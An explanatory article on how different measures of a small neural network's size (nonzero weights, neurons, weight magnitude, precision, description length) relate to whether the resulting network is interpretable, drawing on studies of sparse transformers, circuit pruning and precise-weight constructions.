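# Which measure of a small neural network favours solutions people can read

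## Five ways to measure a small network, and what makes one readable

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights fit about equally well, and researchers tend to prefer a small network among them because it takes less computation to run, and they expect it to do better on new inputs and to be easier to understand. But "small" can mean few nonzero weights, few neurons, weights close to zero, weights that need few digits, or a short description of the whole network, and which of two networks is smaller often depends on the meaning used. If training searches for the smallest network that does a task, which meaning of "smallest" leads to one that a person can read?

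A neuron is the network's basic unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (often with one more adjustable number, the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same shape between −1 and 1. Both curves are almost flat far from zero. For example, σ(15) is within a millionth of 1. A sigmoid neuron with a total far from zero therefore acts as an on/off switch. This is called saturation, and people who set weights by hand often use large round weights to produce it.

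### A network of ten weights

*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, contains a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and gives the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller. It has two ReLU neurons, A and B, and ten weights. The trained version gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC's researchers worked out why, and then wrote their own version in which every weight is +1 or −1.

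In the hand-built version, A holds max(0, x₀) after the first number and B holds max(0, −x₀), so A − B equals x₀. When the second number arrives, A becomes ReLU(x₁ − A + B), which is max(0, x₁ − x₀), and B becomes max(0, x₀ − x₁). The output score for "first position" is the new A minus the new B, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for "second position" is its negative. The network picks the position with the larger score, so it is subtracting one number from the other and checking the sign, which gives the right answer for every pair of unequal numbers. The trained version works in much the same way, but it makes errors because in part of its range the coefficients on x₀ and x₁ match only to about one part in 2,000.

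### What counts as readable

A network is readable if a person can explain its weights as a rule and follow that rule to predict the network's output on new inputs. The rule must come from the particular values of the weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes such a rule from an explanation of the architecture, which can hold for every setting of the weights, in which case it doesn't show what a given trained network has learned.

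One sign of a readable network is that its weights take only a few round values, as in ARC's hand-built network. Another is that single units stand for conditions that have names. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while holding most weights at zero. In one model, they found a unit that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

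A readable network should also keep working after small changes to its weights. If someone changes one of the two +1 weights between A and B to 1.01, the hand-built network goes wrong on about one pair in 2,500 (for pairs drawn from a normal distribution), so a rough copy still mostly works. A finely tuned weight, by contrast, must be exact to many digits or the network breaks. A network that follows a rule should also keep following it far outside the training data. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained a network on sums of integers up to 20 and could then prove from its weights that it adds any two integers.

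These signs are indirect. A more direct test is to have somebody write down the network's rule and then compare it with the network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a network that plays the video game Breakout, whose weights the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single reply. Two language models separately translated the weights into Python. They had the game's rules but did not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The plan they recovered is short. One pair of units registers the ball's direction, another four work out which column it will come down in, and the next layer sends the paddle there. Although language models did the translating, a person can read the Python.

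Correct behaviour and readability can each occur without the other. Goworek and colleagues also translated Breakout networks that scored 14 and 1, where Astra's averaged about 500, and the translations again matched the networks in every state, including their bad moves. In one model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit (the part of a network that is enough to perform one task) that decides how many brackets should close a Python list. It measures nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding text. They inferred that a long enough list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. The circuit is readable because a person could foresee this failure from how it works.

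The reverse case is a larger *AlgZoo* network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has 16 neurons and 432 weights, few enough to fit on a single printed page. As of January 2026, ARC could describe five of the neurons fairly well, but most of the others had too many connections to untangle. ARC sets a demanding standard, since it wants an explanation good enough to estimate the network's accuracy without sampling.

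Experiments rarely measure readability itself. They usually use stand-ins, and a network can do well on one and badly on another. Much of the work on description length measures whether a network generalises perfectly. Gao and colleagues count the connections in the smallest circuit that can do a task, and say that this is only a proxy. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test one weight at a time. They delete the weight, have a language model write a short description of the places in a text where the deletion matters, and restore the weight only where the description applies. The weight passes if restoring it there repairs at least three quarters of the damage, restoring it everywhere else repairs at most one quarter, and the description reliably works on unseen text. In the best of their four models, about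 15% of the nonzero weights passed.

### The five measures

Training minimises an objective with two parts:

objective = E(w) + λ · C(w)

Here E is the error on the training examples, C is the size of the network with weights w₁, …, w_d under the chosen measure, and λ is a number the engineer picks to set how much extra error to accept for a given reduction in size.

The nonzero-weight count, or L0, is the number of weights wᵢ that are not zero. A weight of 1,000 counts the same as a weight of 0.001. Louizos, Welling and Kingma stress in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) that penalizing L0 therefore does not shrink the weights that remain. They also note that L0 is hard to minimize. The count changes only when a weight reaches or leaves zero, so it cannot guide training by small steps, and d weights allow 2^d patterns of zeros.

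The neuron count is the number of units that apply a nonlinear function. For a network with k layers of n₁, …, n_k such units, the count is n₁ + … + n_k. Each neuron counts once, whether it has two incoming weights or ten thousand.

A magnitude penalty adds up the sizes of the weights:

L1 = |w₁| + … + |w_d|

L2 = w₁² + … + w_d²

L1 pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so it can make weights exactly zero. L2 pushes less as a weight shrinks, so most weights end up small but not zero. Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, is closely related to L2.

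Precision is the number of bits to which someone must specify a weight before the network works. To measure it, round the weight to b significant binary digits and find the smallest b for which the error stays within some tolerance ε:

precision = the smallest b with E(w rounded to b digits) ≤ E(w) + ε

The C in the objective is the sum of this measure over all weights. The measure depends on how the rest of the network uses the weight, unlike the other measures of a single weight.

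Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to write down the data using the network. It is usually written |H| + |D:H|, where H is the hypothesis (the network) and D is the data. If the network gives probability q to the symbol that actually comes next, encoding that symbol takes −log₂ q bits, which is zero when q is 1, one when q is 1/2, and about ten when q is 1/1000. The total over the data is the cross-entropy error that most training minimises, so |D:H| replaces E and |H| replaces C. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best network is the one with the smallest sum.

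Lan and colleagues get |H| by writing out the number of units, then each unit's function, connections with their weights, and bias. A function that just passes on the unit's total adds no extra bits, ReLU and sigmoid each add 4, and a hard step from 0 to 1 adds 8.

### Magnitude and precision

A weight's size does not show how precisely it must be specified, so a small weight is not necessarily a simple one. A weight of 127 that saturates a sigmoid could often be 100 or 150 with no visible effect, so it is large but needs little precision. A weight of 0.02234 may be harmless to round, or the network may depend on its last digit.

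Standard number formats treat the two properties separately. Computers store a weight in binary scientific notation, as a sign, a power of two and a string of leading digits. Float32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the power and 23 for the digits. It also assumes a leading 1 that it doesn't store, which gives 24 significant binary digits, or about 7 decimal ones. Float64 has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Because the power of two is separate, shrinking a weight does not reduce its number of significant digits. Neighbouring float32 values are about 0.0000076 apart near 127 and about 0.0000000019 apart near 0.02234.

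A magnitude penalty can therefore leave a lot of information in place. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, illustrate this with an older construction that packs a string of bits s₁, s₂, … into one fraction:

(2s₁ + 1)/4 + (2s₂ + 1)/16 + (2s₃ + 1)/64 + …

The string 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. To recover the first bit, check whether the number is above one half. However long the string, the number stays below 1, and so does its square. A float32 number has room for 12 such bits and a float64 number for 26. (The original construction stored the string in a neuron's output and not in a weight, but the arithmetic is the same.)

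The nonzero-weight count (L0) has the same gap, but it is wider. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, note that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in a single weight. That would take unlimited digits, and a float64 weight has only 64 bits. Even so, L0 would count that weight the same as a weight of 1.

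### The price of three weights

A code for weights should give short strings to simple values. The fraction code of Lan and colleagues writes each weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. It writes a whole number as a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0 as a separator, then the digits themselves, so that a decoder knows where the number ends. For the weight +2/5, the sign is written as 1. The numerator 2 is 10 in binary, which has two digits, so it becomes 11010. The denominator 5 is 101, which has three digits, so it becomes 1110101. The total is 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

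The table shows how three weights score on every measure. For precision, we assume the network works as long as the weight is within 1% of its intended value.

| Weight | Nonzero weights (L0) | Neurons added | Absolute value (L1) | Square (L2) | Precision (bits to come within 1%) | Fraction code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1 | 0 | 127 | 16,129 | 1 | 19 bits |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6 | 13 bits |
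| 0.02234 = 1117/50,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.02234 | about 0.0005 | 5 | 57 bits |

L0 and the neuron count are the same for all three weights. The L2 penalty for 127 is about 32 million times the penalty for 0.02234, while the fraction code uses a third as many bits for 127 as for 0.02234. The order in the precision column is different again, because 127 is within 1% of 128, a power of two that needs only one significant binary digit. If the network needed exact values, 127 would take 7 binary digits, and no number of digits would be enough for 1/10 or 0.02234, since neither has a finite binary expansion. Abudy and colleagues, who compare 1/10 with 0.02234, take this as a reason to count bits in fractions, since people find 1/10 simple even though a computer cannot store it exactly.

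The fraction code only roughly matches which numbers people find round. It uses 19 bits for both 100 and 127 but 21 bits for 128, which is why Lan, Chemla and Katzir picked 127 as the large weight in a network they built by hand. In ARC's hand-built network, the code uses 7 bits for each +1 or −1, so the ten weights take 70 bits, compared with 320 in float32. The trained version has the same number of nonzero weights and the same two neurons, so only a measure that depends on the weights' values can distinguish the two networks.

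The number of bits a weight needs also depends on how much rounding error is acceptable. Lan, Chemla and Katzir convert trained weights to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. For 0.02234 that is 21/940, which is off by about 0.002% and takes 33 bits instead of 57. If an error of about half a per cent is acceptable, the weight can be stored as 1/45, which takes 17 bits.

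## Counting nonzero weights: the case for sparse networks

L0 counts nonzero weights, so 127, 1/10 and 0.02234 each add one to the total. The case for this measure is that a person reading a network spends most of their effort following connections and comparatively little on the digits of the weights. Tracing one neuron's behaviour back through two layers means following about 4 million paths if every neuron takes input from 2,048 others, but only 16 if each takes input from four.

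A second problem with dense networks (those with few or no zero weights) is that many of their connections do nothing useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example from a one-layer model. The model's strongest direct connection from the text fragment "IN" is to the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it does little harm, but anyone who read off the largest weights would find a rule that the model does not follow. Such interference arises because many connections share a small number of channels.

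Turner, Wu and Batson also tried to clean up the model after training. They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions and recognisable features, then deleted the connections with the least effect on the output. Deleting 85% of them made the model only slightly worse but still left about 50 million to read. Training a network with few nonzero weights from the start avoids this problem. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes this as a very straightforward way to be sure that a network has few interactions and no interference, at a "terrible cost" in computing.

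### Training with most weights at zero

The count of nonzero weights cannot guide training by small steps, so Louizos, Welling and Kingma gave each weight a random gate in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. The weight becomes θ · z, where θ is an ordinary number and z is the gate, which is 0 when closed. Training adjusts the probability π that the gate is open. The expected number of nonzero weights is the sum of all the π's, which changes smoothly.

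The error must also change smoothly, so the method draws each gate z from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly (for example, to run from −0.1 to 1.1), and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A gate can then be exactly closed and still respond to small changes in its settings. Keeping the weights small as well requires a separate L2 penalty.

Gao and colleagues use a simpler method. After every step of AdamW, a standard training algorithm, they keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At that rate, a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs would keep two on average, but a separate rule is meant to leave each neuron at least four weights so that fewer neurons permanently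 stop activating. They also tried the random gates on a small language task and got slightly higher error at every level of sparsity.

Two parts of this recipe depend on the size of the weights. Keeping only the largest entries removes small weights even if the network relies on them, and AdamW applies weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the weights that remain. Gao and colleagues do not report how large the remaining weights are or how many digits of precision they need. Their models therefore show the effect of a low L0 combined with a mild magnitude penalty. A pure L0 objective would not discourage huge or finely tuned weights, so it might produce different networks.

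### Circuits 16 times smaller

The models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on Python code written by GPT-4 models. To measure how readable the transformers are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

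For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that still performs it with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They attach an on/off mask to every node, meaning each neuron and each channel through which a layer reads or writes. A node whose mask is off is fixed at its average value over the training text. They keep the weights fixed and train the masks to minimise the task error plus a penalty for each node that stays on. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between the remaining nodes.

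The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicts Python equally well. In the reverse test, freezing only the nodes in the circuit and leaving the rest of the network running made the model much worse at the task. So the circuits are both sufficient and necessary, at least by this way of deleting nodes.

### Closing a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. From each token's list, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far. The softmax function then exponentiates these products and divides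 each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

In the string-closing circuit, an early layer contains the two quotation-mark units, one for any opening mark and one for the type of mark. A later attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head gives most of its attention to the opening quotation mark and copies whether it was double or single. A positive output makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark.

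A circuit like this does not need exact weights. Suppose the product of query and key is 10 at the quotation mark and 0 at 99 other tokens. The mark's share of the attention is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 99), or about 99.6%. If the product is 12, the share is 99.9%. The softmax is saturated, so a 20% error in the product hardly affects the result.

The circuit is also fairly well separated from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and the two channels in the attention head have 41 edges, of which this task uses 9. Gao and colleagues think somebody could have found the circuit just by following edges, without knowing the task beforehand.

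### Counting brackets by averaging

The simplified bracket-counting circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. An opening bracket turns on a detector. An attention head whose query is nearly zero attends equally to every token, so it averages the detector over all the text so far and writes the result to a single channel. A second head applies a threshold to this average. The model closes two brackets if the average is above the threshold and one if it is not.

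The circuit can misclassify a long nested list as flat. In a made-up example, a nested list has two opening brackets in its first 20 tokens, so the average is 0.1. A flat list of the same length has one opening bracket and an average of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates the two. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average also falls to 0.05, and the circuit classifies it as flat.

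The full model makes this mistake too. Gao and colleagues also produced the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model close two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also make errors on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

This circuit has very few connections, but it still computes with a graded quantity. The strength of one signal represents nesting depth, and the answer depends on how that strength compares with a threshold. The connections alone are enough to explain why long lists cause errors, but working out the length at which errors begin also requires the values of the weights.

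L0 does nothing to discourage this, because it counts a connection that carries a graded signal the same as one that carries a yes or no. Gao and colleagues tested how common graded signals are by allowing each node in a circuit only two values and measuring how much worse the circuit became. For a fixed total number of weights, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. The results are noisy, but they suggest that when a network has fewer connections, each one tends to carry more information. Making a network sparser gave smaller circuits, but also signals that were harder to reduce to on and off.

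Graded signals can still be readable. One node in the bracket circuit has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. The values of other nodes increase steadily through a text so that a head attends more to recent tokens. But the later digits could also hold other, hidden information, since mathematicians have proved that a few exact weights can replace a great many rough ones. Nothing in Gao and colleagues' results suggests that their networks do this, but the researchers did not test for it.

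The bracket circuit is also less tidy than its four edges suggest. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons left out of the simplified version have another 1,217. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two signals to compensate. They did this kind of analysis for three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they could describe the main steps but not a clean circuit. Most of the evidence that sparse circuits are readable is therefore the edge count, which is a proxy for readability.

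### The cost of naming the nonzero weights

A description of a sparse network has to specify which weights are nonzero as well as their values. L0 ignores this cost. Gao and colleagues remark that it comes to roughly L0 · log N bits, where N is the total number of weights, including the zeros. A closer estimate, when few weights are nonzero, is

bits to name the positions ≈ L0 · (log₂(N / L0) + 1.44)

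If a network has 100 million weights and one million are nonzero, identifying which ones are nonzero takes about 8.1 bits per nonzero weight. If it has a billion weights and the same number are nonzero, this takes about 11.4 bits each, so the description is 3.3 million bits longer although L0 is the same. The fraction code uses 7 bits to write a weight of +1 or −1, so in a very sparse network with simple weights, the positions of the nonzero weights can take up most of the description.

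So when two networks have equal L0, the wider one is less simple and has more freedom to fit the data. Gao and colleagues found that it is also more readable. When they made a model wider and kept L0 fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. One reason is that the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections. The extra bits also describe which unit feeds which, and this is much easier for a person to interpret than the same number of bits in the last digits of a weight.

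### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A small circuit explains a network only if the network works that way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) argues that the pruning method can produce circuits that look convincing but are wrong. He trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories, then pruned them for three tasks. The main result mostly held up, with all three sparse models having smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, and two of them on the third.

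He then pruned for a nonsensical task that the model had no reason to learn. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods,", the circuit had to output "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Real tasks do need fewer nodes, but because pruning can also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, finding one is weak evidence that the network contains it.

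Drori also compared circuits with the models they came from. In one full model, an attention head attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned version, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, and the circuit works only because its remaining value nodes respond to little except names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One is active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

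Drori's most telling test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. He pruned only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of those 77 circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong because they used the second rule.

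Part of the explanation is normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard size. Deleting most of the nodes makes the total smaller, and normalisation then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes that each contributed a little to the right answer can appear to be enough on their own. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given error became much larger. The fix was only partial, since circuits from one model then handled same-gender sentences better but circuits from another handled them worse.

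These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as Drori says. He also fixed deleted nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average value. He switched from averages to zero because zero gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although with averages the circuit for the simple pronoun task had about 100 nodes.

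Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is better supported than most because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. A circuit that was only an artifact of pruning would be unlikely to do that. Most of their other circuits have no comparable test. They acknowledge that freezing nodes at an average is a weaker check than causal scrubbing, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant values with values from other texts.

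*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) corrected for some of these problems in a study of image classifiers. Zhang took a trained vision transformer, deleted 70% or 90% of its weights, and retrained it to recover accuracy. The study limited the effect of normalisation and compared only circuits that matched their own models' decisions equally well. In the dense model, the circuit for recognising one class of image contained 15% of the nodes on average. In the four main pruned models, circuits were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They contained roughly 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights from the whole network.

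The same objection applies to part of the 16-fold difference, since Gao and colleagues counted edges, and a circuit in a sparse model has few edges per node whatever it computes. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on most comparisons. Zhang started from a finished dense network and kept 10% to 30% of the weights, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their models to be sparse and kept as little as 0.1%. Deleting weights from a network that has already learned a tangled solution may leave a solution that is still tangled but has fewer weights.

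### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim delete a single weight, rather than pruning the network, and test whether a short description can predict where in a text the deletion matters. They ran this test on one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, on a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and on Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight has to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

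| Model | Same text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues' model) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori's model) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori's model) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those models learned from the same stories. On the strict test, the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The gap is much smaller in the first column, where a description can succeed by fitting coincidences in one text. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions passed the strict test. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the percentages by up to about 30 points on a less strict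 version of the test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

A low L0 can make it practical to examine every weight into a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero incoming weights, so the researchers could examine them all. They found that different weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at when the neuron was active would have called it a number detector and missed these differences.

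Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a simple role that can't be described in the form the test requires, a short Python condition on nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best condition that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 0.75 is a pass. When the condition could also use the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83. The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes or why it has its value, so a finely tuned weight could pass.

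### What sparsity costs, and cheaper substitutes

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference arises because AI chips get their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers, while the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered through its matrices. The researchers also could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train leading models this way, but they hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two. Changing a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which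 mark the dense model predicted.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a finished dense model and replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. They did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI language model, then retrained the nonzero values without changing which ones were zero. The factored model had about 27 million nonzero weights and predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number. The method needed 21 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for training the sparse model. The two models' circuits were about the same size on two of four tasks. On the other two, deleting the circuit barely hurt the model trained sparse, while the factored model's circuits passed this check. Both models were only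 mildly sparse, with about 68% of the weights at zero, so the comparison does not show that factoring can match the cleanest circuits, found when only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

Limiting how many units are active at once may also help make networks readable. Besides setting most weights to zero, Gao and colleagues let only about a quarter of the units at each point in the network be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity much more strongly but kept the weights dense. In each layer of their small story-writing model, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active on any token. A language model wrote a description of each neuron in a sample of 100 and used it to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts stories equally well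 and 50% for guessing. So neurons can have clear meanings without a low L0. But each of these neurons still has 256 incoming weights, which makes it much harder to work out why the neuron becomes active than if it had nine.

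## Counting neurons, and how precise weights can replace them

Neurons are the parts of a network that a person can most easily name. Labelling the six units that track the ball explains much of the Breakout network. An extra neuron is one more thing to name, while an extra connection often only adjusts a unit that already has a name. Short rules also tend to need few neurons, as in ARC's hand-built network for comparing two numbers, which has two neurons. So a penalty on neurons should favour networks that follow short rules.

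Theorists usually measure a network's size by its number of neurons, or sometimes its number of connections. *The Effect of Weight Precision on the Neuron Count* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2024) points out that neither count depends on the digits in the weights, and proves that a few very precise weights can therefore replace an enormous number of neurons. But a penalty on neurons can make a network harder to read even without very precise weights.

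### Two features in one neuron

Suppose a network has to track whether a text is in French (a) and whether it mentions chess (b), where each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the network has only one neuron for both, it can compute

h = ReLU(1 + a − b)

The value of h is 1 for most texts, 2 for French ones and 0 for ones that mention chess, and later layers can tell these values apart. The scheme fails on French texts about chess, because the two features cancel and h is 1 again. If such texts are rare, the mistakes add little to the total error. Researchers use the term superposition when a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

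French raises this neuron's activation and chess lowers it, which doesn't match any named concept. Having fewer neurons to label therefore makes each label harder to find. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that wider models had smaller circuits at the same L0. The 16-neuron *AlgZoo* network, which ARC could only partly explain, also suggests that a network with few neurons isn't necessarily readable.

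A network can also pack binary features together without any errors, by storing them as the binary digits of one neuron's value. For example, the neuron h = a + 2b takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each combination of a and b. A later unit can recover b by checking whether h is at least 2, and subtracting 2b from h then gives a. Ten features would need weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and later layers would have to distinguish 1,024 levels of a single neuron.

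### Storing answers as digits

He and Papakonstantinou apply the same idea to the weights. They consider functions that take n yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. A truth table describes such a function completely by listing its answer for each of the 2^n combinations of inputs.

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every Boolean function of n inputs needs a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, if the gates are AND, OR and NOT with at most two inputs each. He proved this by counting: there are 2^(2^n) different functions, and too few smaller circuits to compute most of them. This argument fails for neural networks with weights of unlimited precision, because even a small network can have infinitely many weight settings. Papakonstantinou and He prove that a ReLU network of size 2^(n/2), up to a constant factor, can compute any Boolean function of n inputs. In an earlier version of the work,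 *Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they describe this as using weights to "buy" exponentially many neurons for free.

Their construction uses two small building blocks. The first is a comparison, written [x ≥ c], which outputs 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers it is

y = ReLU(x − c + 1)

[x ≥ c] = ReLU(y − ReLU(y − 1))

If x is below c, then y is 0 and so is the output. If x is c or more, then y is at least 1, and the inner ReLU subtracts everything above 1, so the output is 1. For example, when c = 8, x = 7 gives y = 0 and an output of 0, while x = 13 gives y = 6 and an output of 6 − 5 = 1. To test whether x equals c, the network adds [x ≥ c] and [x ≤ c] and checks whether the total reaches 2.

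The second building block is a switch that passes on u when z is 1 and v when z is 0:

switch(z, u, v) = ReLU(u − (1 − z) · M) + ReLU(v − z · M)

M is a constant larger than any value of u or v. When z is 1, the second term is the ReLU of a negative number, so it equals 0 and only u remains. When z is 0, only v remains.

The network splits the n inputs into two halves. It stores one number for each possible setting of the first half, and the binary digits of that number are the answers for every setting of the second half. Equality tests and switches select the number for the given first half. The network then reads that number's digits one at a time, starting with the most significant. It compares the number with the highest power of two to see whether that digit is 1, subtracts the power if it is, and moves on to the next. It outputs the digit at the position given by the second half.

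### A worked example with four inputs

For example, one function tests whether a four-bit number, from 0 to 15, is prime. Its truth table has 16 entries, which split into four groups of four according to the first two bits of the input. Each group forms a binary number, in which the outputs for inputs ending in 00, 01, 10 and 11 are the digits worth 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| First two bits | Numbers covered | Prime? (1 = yes) | Stored number |
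|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| 01 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 10 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 8 |
| 11 | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

If the input is 5, or 0101 in binary, the first half is 01, so the network selects the stored number 10. The second half is also 01, so it needs the digit worth 2. The network first checks that 10 is at least 8, then subtracts 8, leaving 2. This is less than 4, so the digit worth 4 is 0. It is at least 2, so the digit worth 2 is 1, and the network answers that 5 is prime. For the input 6, or 0110, the network selects the same stored number but copies the digit worth 4, which is 0.

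The stored numbers have to be exact. Changing the 8 in the third row to 7 changes its binary digits from 1000 to 0111, which makes all four answers in that row wrong. The network then classifies 8, 9 and 10 as prime and 11 as not prime.

The stored numbers are also the only part of the network that depends on the function. Replacing 12, 10, 8 and 2 with 3, 1, 2 and 0 makes the same network recognise square numbers. A person could understand every comparison and switch without learning that the network has anything to do with primes. They could decode the stored numbers into a table of answers, and with 16 entries they might spot the pattern. A table with a million entries would be much too long to serve as a rule that a person could follow.

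### Twenty inputs

A function of 20 inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 truth-table entries. Ignoring constants, the construction needs 1,024 stored numbers of 1,024 binary digits each, and a circuit of ordinary gates needs 2^20/20, or about 52,000 gates. The stored numbers contain 1,024 × 1,024 digits in total, as many as the truth table has entries, so the network does not compress the function.

The network saves neurons by using the same ones to peel off digits whichever stored number it selects, so it needs about 1,024 selection steps and 1,024 peeling steps. The total is lowest when there are as many stored numbers as digits in each. Storing all 1,048,576 digits in a single number would take over a million peeling steps, and storing each digit as its own number would take as many selection steps.

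Constant factors matter at this size. By a rough count, selecting takes about 12 neurons per stored number and peeling about 18 per digit, so the actual network would have around 31,000 neurons, which is fewer than 52,000 gates but not by much. For the four-bit prime example, the construction takes more than 100 neurons, while about a dozen ordinary gates are enough. The network's advantage grows quickly with n, and at 40 inputs it needs around 31 million neurons, against 27 billion gates.

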